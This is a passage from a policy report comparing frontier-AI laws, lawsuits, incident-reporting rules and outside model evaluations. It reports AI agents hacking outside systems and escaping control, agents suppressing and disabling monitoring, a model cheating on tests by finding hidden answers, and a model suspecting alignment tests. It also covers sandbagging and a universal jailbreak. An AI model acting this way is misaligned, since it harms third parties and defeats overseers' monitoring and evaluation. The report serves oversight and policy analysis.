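| What only the authority receives | Notice that a model crosses the threshold; the full framework and model report; incident reports | Incident reports; summaries of in-house risk | Registration details; incident reports; summaries of in-house risk |
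| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Outside evaluation of the model under the Code, with exceptions | None required, but a lab must disclose whether it used outside evaluators | None required |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
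| Start | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Like the other two state laws, it covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. KTVU reports in *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) that SB 315 is also the first American law to require outside safety auditors.

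Two other California bills deal with auditing AI developers. The 2025 drafts of SB 813 provided for state-approved private organisations to verify developers' safety practices. Early versions also gave verified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 provided for a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither draft required every lab to be audited, so the bills would have done more to increase the supply of trustworthy auditors than the demand for them.

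None of the three state laws sets a level of risk that a model may not exceed. New York's legislature passed such a limit in 2025, banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal before the law was final. SB 53 requires a developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, but an analysis by the California State Assembly notes that the law doesn't prescribe a standard for the developer's documents.

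SB 53 makes a lab's own promises enforceable. A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its published framework or for making a materially false statement about following it. This is probably the law's most useful provision, but it discourages firm commitments, because a company that writes "we will" takes on a legal risk it could avoid by writing "we may".

### The European code and its exceptions

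Under the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The Act describes these duties in a few lines, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, gives detailed steps for meeting them. Companies don't have to sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission that its own method is adequate.

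Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, and good information security. If they need confidential material, they must agree to protect it. There are two exceptions:

- The lab can show that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests of dangerous abilities, and the lab must have no reason to expect materially different risks.
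- The lab looked for qualified evaluators early enough and could not find any. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The lab must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception is sensible for small updates, since there are too few outside evaluators to fully assess every minor version. But the lab makes the comparison using its own tests, and a model that can deliberately score badly might be mistaken for a safer one. The second exception has a bigger weakness. Few evaluators are qualified in subjects such as biological weapons, and a lab can deter them by offering little time or restrictive terms. The Commission can question how seriously the lab searched, but by then the model may be on sale.

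The Code also requires a signatory to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of release. The report covers the tests, the remaining risks and the reasons for accepting them. OpenAI did not publish its full argument for accepting Astra's risks, but the AI Office should have received a report if OpenAI released the model in Europe.

The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can be before training ends. Signatories to the Code are also expected to assess risks throughout a model's life. The sensible reading is that the EU can examine how a lab developed a model it sells in Europe. A research model that its developer never intended to sell, like the OpenAI model in the attack on Hugging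 Face, probably falls outside most of these duties.

### California's reports on in-house use

SB 53 covers this kind of model more directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, making California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

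The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of these in-house risks. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and gives the office in writing. The office therefore receives regular information about models that the public may not know exist.

That improves visibility, but only slightly. The office gets a summary rather than the full assessment, the company chooses the assessment method, and the law doesn't give the office power to test the model or question the staff. The summaries also depend on how well the company understands its own models. In late June 2026, OpenAI's responders let the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack continue. A summary written in good faith at that point could have described the risk as under control.

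A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a new model available to others, so the requirement doesn't cover models that stay in-house. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that labs can also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish.

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments for its latest releases, including for loss of control, even though it had committed to doing so, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. If the group is right, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, which requires a lab to follow its own framework. But only the attorney general can seek a penalty under the law. An outside group can point out that an assessment is missing but cannot force the company to publish it.

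### Incidents that California's law leaves out

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

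The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. California officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Mission Local reports that the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models and the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI's agents in May did not meet it either.

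The fourth category makes the Hugging Face decision more debatable than it first appears. The agents did try to deceive, in an evaluation designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. But fooling a test's scoring isn't clearly the same as subverting the company's controls, and the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is open to interpretation. A later case seems to fit the category better. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used in-house had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those agents were apparently doing ordinary work rather than taking a test.

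The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report on that discovery. The state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on the incidents it is notified of. It will be anonymous, so readers won't learn which models were involved (Johnson, 2025). Anonymity may make companies more willing to report borderline cases, but it also means the yearly report won't help customers choose between models.

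Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, proposed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required outside auditors. Newsom vetoed it, and Wiener now argues that Newsom should have signed it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the law to require labs to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. The rule is a good one, although OpenAI had already started improving its monitoring and would have less to change than a competitor that had not.

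With no federal statute, California's decisions also affect people elsewhere. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements SB 53 will influence AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. A narrow reading of "critical safety incident" could spread too, since New York's law uses similar concepts.

### China's filing rules

China regulates AI services before they reach the public. Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The assessment focuses heavily on content, such as whether the model produces politically forbidden answers, but also covers discrimination, privacy and training data.

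Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the market until they are satisfied with it, a power American regulators lack. But the 2023 rules do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A lab in Beijing could train a very capable model and use it in-house without filing under these rules. The filing system barely addresses loss of control, and it is even less useful than SB 53's summaries as a check on in-house use.

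### Washington's voluntary accord

The Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders instead of a general AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director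 as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Clayton knows how an audit regime works from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the auditing of listed companies, but no statute lets him impose such a regime on an AI lab.

The accord may have some indirect legal effect. A company that falsely tells customers or investors it has met these commitments could face a deception claim under existing laws. A company that signs and then says very little runs less of that risk.

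The federal government can intervene despite the lack of a statute. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports, which is a stronger intervention than anything the three state laws provide for. But no agreed standard determines when the government may do this, what evidence it needs or how a company can appeal.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's alternative

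The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July 2026. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was among its first supporters. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with duties that increase with the size of the developer. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules.

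The bill has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. In November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico story cited by Lau and colleagues. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

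The rule on state laws is probably the most important part of the bill. A national audit requirement would clearly benefit the public if stricter state rules stayed in force. If the bill completely replaced state laws, its value would depend on how well a federal agency enforced it, and states could no longer respond to problems that Congress had missed.

Anthropic has shown legislators its own draft legislation. Under it, the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Registered evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a danger to the Commerce Department, which could then ask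 a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend a model's development, release or in-house use.

Anthropic had good reason to want that last rule after its experience in June. Requiring the government to convince a judge would protect labs from arbitrary or political decisions, and the bill would still give the government a rare and clear power to stop in-house use. But "imminent" is a demanding test. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly not have met it, and a danger that experts expect to become serious in six months might not either. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's.

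The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January if it has not passed by then. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models once they control Congress, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). With 56 senators, Democrats will be four short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, and further short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto.

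### Regulators in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model through an interface or by examining its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the tests. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, far more than an American state could collect for a single violation.

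The Commission has begun with requests for information, and does not seem to have announced a fine or a restriction against a lab by the start of December. This is a reasonable way to start, because a regulator needs to know what a company did before deciding whether it broke the law. The Commission can fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers, while an outside evaluator invited in by a lab has no comparable power.

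A US Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which therefore cannot have prompted it. The agency enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices and can compel companies to answer questions. It could act if a lab had made false claims about its safety measures, even though no federal law requires those measures. However, it usually can't fine a company for a first offence under that law, and must first obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. The inquiry does not seem to have led to a case against any lab yet.

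### California sues OpenAI

California took the most forceful action. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two general laws that legislators wrote long before frontier models existed:

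- The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models.
- The law of public nuisance lets the state stop conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California alleges that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

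California's complaint describes the attack as foreseeable. The state alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs of escape. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and repeatedly put growth ahead of safety.

Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. Some may have been as minor as an agent opening a website it had no permission to use. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with public information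 and redacted messages. Outsiders know the figure only because a state with subpoena power asked for it, and they still can't judge how serious most of the incidents were.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that California was suing one company over a problem all the big labs have found in their own models, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. He is right that other labs' models have also broken into outside systems. That may be a reason to sue more companies or to adopt a general rule, but it doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI missed warnings and misdescribed its precautions.

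Deception looks easier to prove than nuisance. A court can compare OpenAI's public statements about monitoring and secure testing with what its staff knew at the time. To prove nuisance, California must show harm or danger to a considerable number of people, but the known break-ins hit particular organisations. The state does have a precedent from 2017, when a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable under nuisance law for a danger spread across thousands of homes. However, lead paint was a physical hazard already in those homes, while much of the danger California now alleges lies in future tests.

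The fines would probably be too small to matter. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total much larger. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works. Such an order could cover training and in-house testing. The 2025 agreement on OpenAI's restructuring doesn't clearly give the company's own safety committee the power to stop either one.

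No court has ruled on the claims, and the case could take years. In the meantime, California can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal documents and its staff to testify under oath. Unlike METR's investigators, California's lawyers have not agreed to avoid questions about OpenAI's safeguards.

### The Medicare files

A lesser-known incident shows how little the reporting laws cover. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

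SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Reading private files does not count as death, injury or catastrophic damage, and an agent that enters someone else's system has not necessarily deceived its developer. If the incident had met the law's definition, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report it. A report on 10 September would have been on time only if the company had found out on or after 26 August. The report would have gone to California emergency officials, who may share it with the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not require anyone to tell the victim.

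New York's law will not apply until January 2027. Had it applied, its 72-hour deadline would have run out on 3 September at the latest, but there would have been much the same doubt about whether the incident fit the law's definition.

Under the European code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. Even if OpenAI had discovered the intrusion as late as 31 August, that deadline would have passed on 5 September. However, the rule may not cover this incident. The Act mainly concerns models on the European market, and this agent may have been running on a model still in development. The victim was also outside the EU, so the Commission might not consider the intrusion a risk to Europe.

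Australian privacy law makes the organisation that holds the data responsible for assessing and reporting a breach. An agency that suspects a serious breach of personal information has 30 days to assess it, and must notify the people affected and the privacy regulator if serious harm is likely. The 30 days start only when the agency suspects a breach. If OpenAI's message was the agency's first warning, they began on 10 September and ended on 10 October, almost four months after the intrusion. If the files contained no personal information, the scheme did not apply.

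Data-breach laws generally don't require the intruder to report a break-in, because their drafters assumed that the intruder would be a criminal who would never do so. An AI lab, however, has a legal department and detailed logs, and it may learn of its own intrusion before the victim does. Judging by the published rules, OpenAI probably had no clear legal deadline for telling Australia. The monitoring rule that OpenAI wants California to adopt could help a lab discover such an intrusion sooner. To make sure the victim is warned, legislators would also have to require the lab to notify the system's owner, anywhere in the world, within a fixed number of days.

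## Testing by governments and outside evaluators

The AI Act lets European regulators order a test of a model, but so far most outside tests of unreleased models have been voluntary for the labs. The testers are government institutes or private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. The lab decides what they can examine and, after the tests, whether to release the model.

### How a test is arranged

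OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints parts of the contracts that outside evaluators sign before testing its models. Evaluators must keep confidential the contract's terms and anything they learn from an unreleased model, including the model's answers and their own results. They may use their results for research but need OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI offers all evaluators money or free use of its models, though some decline, and says this compensation never depends on the findings.

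The two sides also agree on the kind of work. Evaluators may run their own tests, try the model on tasks from their field, or review the lab's methods. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them to do harm, and asked outsiders to review the experiment. Few organisations outside the big labs could have repeated it. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to the reviewers' comments, but the reviewers were working from OpenAI's own data.

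Evaluators need different kinds of access to a model depending on what they are testing. To measure what it can do, they need a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal can hide an ability. To test whether the safeguards work, they need the settings that customers will get, and to look for deception, they need the chain of thought. OpenAI has supplied all of these at times, but by default it gives evaluators only the version meant for the public.

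The European code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they can seldom design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer test causes delay, and the lab may also change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

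Finally, the evaluators write up their results, the lab reviews the text, and a summary often appears in the system card. The lab has no general duty to follow the evaluators' advice.

### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is part of the government's science and technology department. It tests what models can do and how well their safeguards work. Labs give it access voluntarily. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

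The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It mainly tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had also renegotiated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was not among the five. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Labs often supply models with reduced safeguards, specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A private evaluator could hardly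 match these arrangements for questions that depend on secret knowledge of weapons or enemy hackers.

CAISI's position is less secure than its workload suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that no statute establishes it permanently. Its previous director, Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon.

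### Thirty days before release

Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). It directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

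Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that a lab that takes part may wait considerably longer than 30 days to sell its model, because public release usually comes after the stage with trusted partners. The designation depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help make biological weapons might not qualify, though CAISI could still test it.

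Much of this arrangement is secret. The White House completed the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the test questions classified makes sense, since labs could train their models on published questions and attackers could learn from them. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing which labs have joined, how many models the government has examined, or what happens if a model does badly.

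Neither institute can order a lab to delay a release, and Trump's order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. The government still has influence in practice. A lab with federal contracts would find it awkward to release a model while officials were objecting, and the administration showed in June, with Anthropic, that it can get models suspended. That power lies with the administration, and CAISI's test results don't automatically trigger it.

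The US government can also affect Britain's access to American models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American officials had reviewed them, a request Britain had no formal way to challenge. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only certain American organisations had access, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had still tested GPT-6 Astra before release. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

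### Three levels of access

The European code promises evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term precisely. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that labs and evaluators can at least describe the access they have agreed on. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the lab tells them | Time |
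|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box | Ask questions and read the answers and chain of thought; use versions with fewer safeguards; turn safety filters on and off | The model's standing instructions; which dangerous subjects its training covered; how its safeguards work; brief statements about the lab's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2: grey-box | Retrain the model on their own examples; see how likely it was to choose each word; see how the filters judged a request | The settings used in the product; a detailed description of the lab's test methods | At least 20 business days |
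| AL3: white-box | Inspect and change the calculations inside the model; choose what retraining rewards; test the filters separately | A detailed breakdown of the training data; full reports and records of the lab's tests | More than 20 business days |

Evaluators with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. If a model never gives dangerous help, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have found the right way to ask. Retraining the model on a few examples can bring out an ability that ordinary questions miss. White-box access may also reveal hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, which is very hard to find from answers alone.

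A dishonest or careless evaluator with deeper access can also leak more. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and access to its internal calculations might help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think labs can control these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, and they consider AL2 clearly feasible now. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a frontier model whose weights were not public.

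The levels depend on the researchers' interpretation of the code, which European officials may not share. They also set a high minimum for testing time, so a one-week test falls short of AL1 no matter how good the access to the model is.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access over the internet to the final model, the chain of thought and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards. It also shared other test scores, details of incidents from in-house use and updated answers to some questions from METR's Frontier Risk Report. This is AL1 access to the model, since METR doesn't mention retraining it, seeing word probabilities or inspecting its internal calculations. The incident details go somewhat beyond what AL1 requires. METR did not state how many days it had, so the evaluation can't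 be placed on the scale for time.

METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup, for instance by finding the expected answer in hidden code. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400.

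METR considered none of these figures reliable. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion partly on the general trend and partly on scores OpenAI had supplied, so METR was not fully independent of the lab on the question most relevant to release.

METR disclosed that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". If a lab used such a right, the evaluator might not be free to tell anyone.

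METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and shared cases of it, since a company that catches cheating might also catch something worse. The attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later weakens that argument, because OpenAI was slow to discover its own part in it. But OpenAI was monitoring the evaluations involved less closely than its products, so METR may have been right about the monitoring it knew of.

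METR also warned that a later model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators cannot determine whether this has happened from a normal pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

### The unfinished check on GPT-5.5

AISI tested the hacking ability and safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the safeguards that works on many requests. This one worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided for the test.

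OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that further outside testing, which it had organised, confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak OpenAI had verified. AISI could not verify that final configuration before release. The government's evidence therefore concerned safeguards that had failed, and the public had only OpenAI's word that the changes worked. Blocking known attacks is also easier than resisting experts who can invent new ones.

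The release may still have been safe, since OpenAI also monitors requests and can ban suspicious users, as Transformer acknowledges. But AISI had already done the difficult part, and another attempt on the final version might have taken only days. The test would be much more useful for deciding on a release if a lab promised to wait for a second attempt whenever the first succeeded.

### Why a good test can mislead

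A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly by making it clear that high scores could lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the chain of thought that the model suspected a test of its alignment. The good result may therefore show honest behaviour, or only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

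Results also depend on the software around the model, which testers call the harness. It provides tools, keeps track of earlier steps and lets the model retry after a failure. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites AISI tests in which allowing the model ten times as much text to work with improved results by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest allowance, so even the best score was a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

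A single test can both understate and overstate what a model can do. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models might achieve more with a skilled person's help or a bigger budget. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

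AISI spent five months preparing this network, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Evaluators may therefore need a harder test to measure how much better the next model is.

### What OpenAI recommends and where evaluators differ

OpenAI wants every evaluation report to state whether it measures a model's ability, tests its safeguards or compares it with other models. It also asks that reports describe the harness and budget, and explain how the evaluators checked for cheating, refusals, faulty questions, answers the model had already seen, and deliberate underperformance. This is sound advice, and much of it would apply equally well to the labs' own system cards. OpenAI also asks evaluators to test its models at least once through Codex, its coding system. That should help them see what customers could do, but they would need other harnesses too to avoid depending on the lab's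 idea of a fair test. The guidance does not cover how to test for misalignment, which is probably the hardest problem.

Evaluators use different methods partly because they want to answer different questions. METR keeps its tasks and scoring as constant as it can so that readers can compare models over time. AISI's cyber tests give models larger budgets to find the limits of what they can do. Apollo pays more attention to what a model writes while reasoning.

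Evaluators also have to decide how to score cheating. METR normally counts it as failure, which cut its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to 6. This makes sense for measuring useful work, but if the concern is a model escaping control, finding an unexpected way around the rules is itself a dangerous ability. Publishing results both ways, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, shows readers how much the choice affects the estimate.

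### When a test harms outsiders

A realistic test can also affect people and systems outside it. In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber evaluation with internet access so that the agents would have the same resources as a human attacker. AISI identified 19 events in which agents acted against real people and systems outside the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began, contained it within about an hour, and told OpenAI six days later. At Irregular, a private testing company, a configuration mistake let OpenAI's models reach the internet and break into a real website.

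AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which AISI published on 1 October 2026, describes tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a reassessment of test design. AISI was then able to resume most of its testing. OpenAI released Astra during the pause. AISI had tested Astra before its release, but it is unclear whether the pause restricted those tests.

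## Audits of whole companies and evaluators placed inside them

Somebody has to examine the company itself to learn whether it monitors the agents its own staff use, who can switch the monitors off, and whether managers saw the bad results before they approved a release. A test of a model can't show these things. For Brundage and colleagues, an auditor's job is to verify what a lab claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

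### From the model to the company

Harm can come from software, from the hardware it runs on, or from how people make decisions about both. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole by one part examined in isolation. For example, a tester who examined only OpenAI's automatic review system might have rated it well, since it later flagged much of the Hugging Face attack. But the system wasn't running on the cyber evaluations, which an auditor would have learned by asking where OpenAI used it.

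The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A single audit can concentrate on one of these, as long as other audits cover the rest. Auditors would examine training processes, how the lab divides its computing power, and records of decisions, and would interview staff. To protect secrets, part of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the lab's premises, or an AI system could summarise them. METR's investigators found at OpenAI that AI analysis can miss important data, so the auditors would still need to check some of the originals.

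An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or incident, and use software to watch for changes in between.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An assurance level describes how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions, unlike Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which describe what an evaluator can do with a model. The lowest assurance level is an audit of limited length, and the highest is continuous verification.

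- AAL-1: Auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. They see some non-public information but rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can vouch mainly for that system, and a company that withheld an important fact could mislead them.
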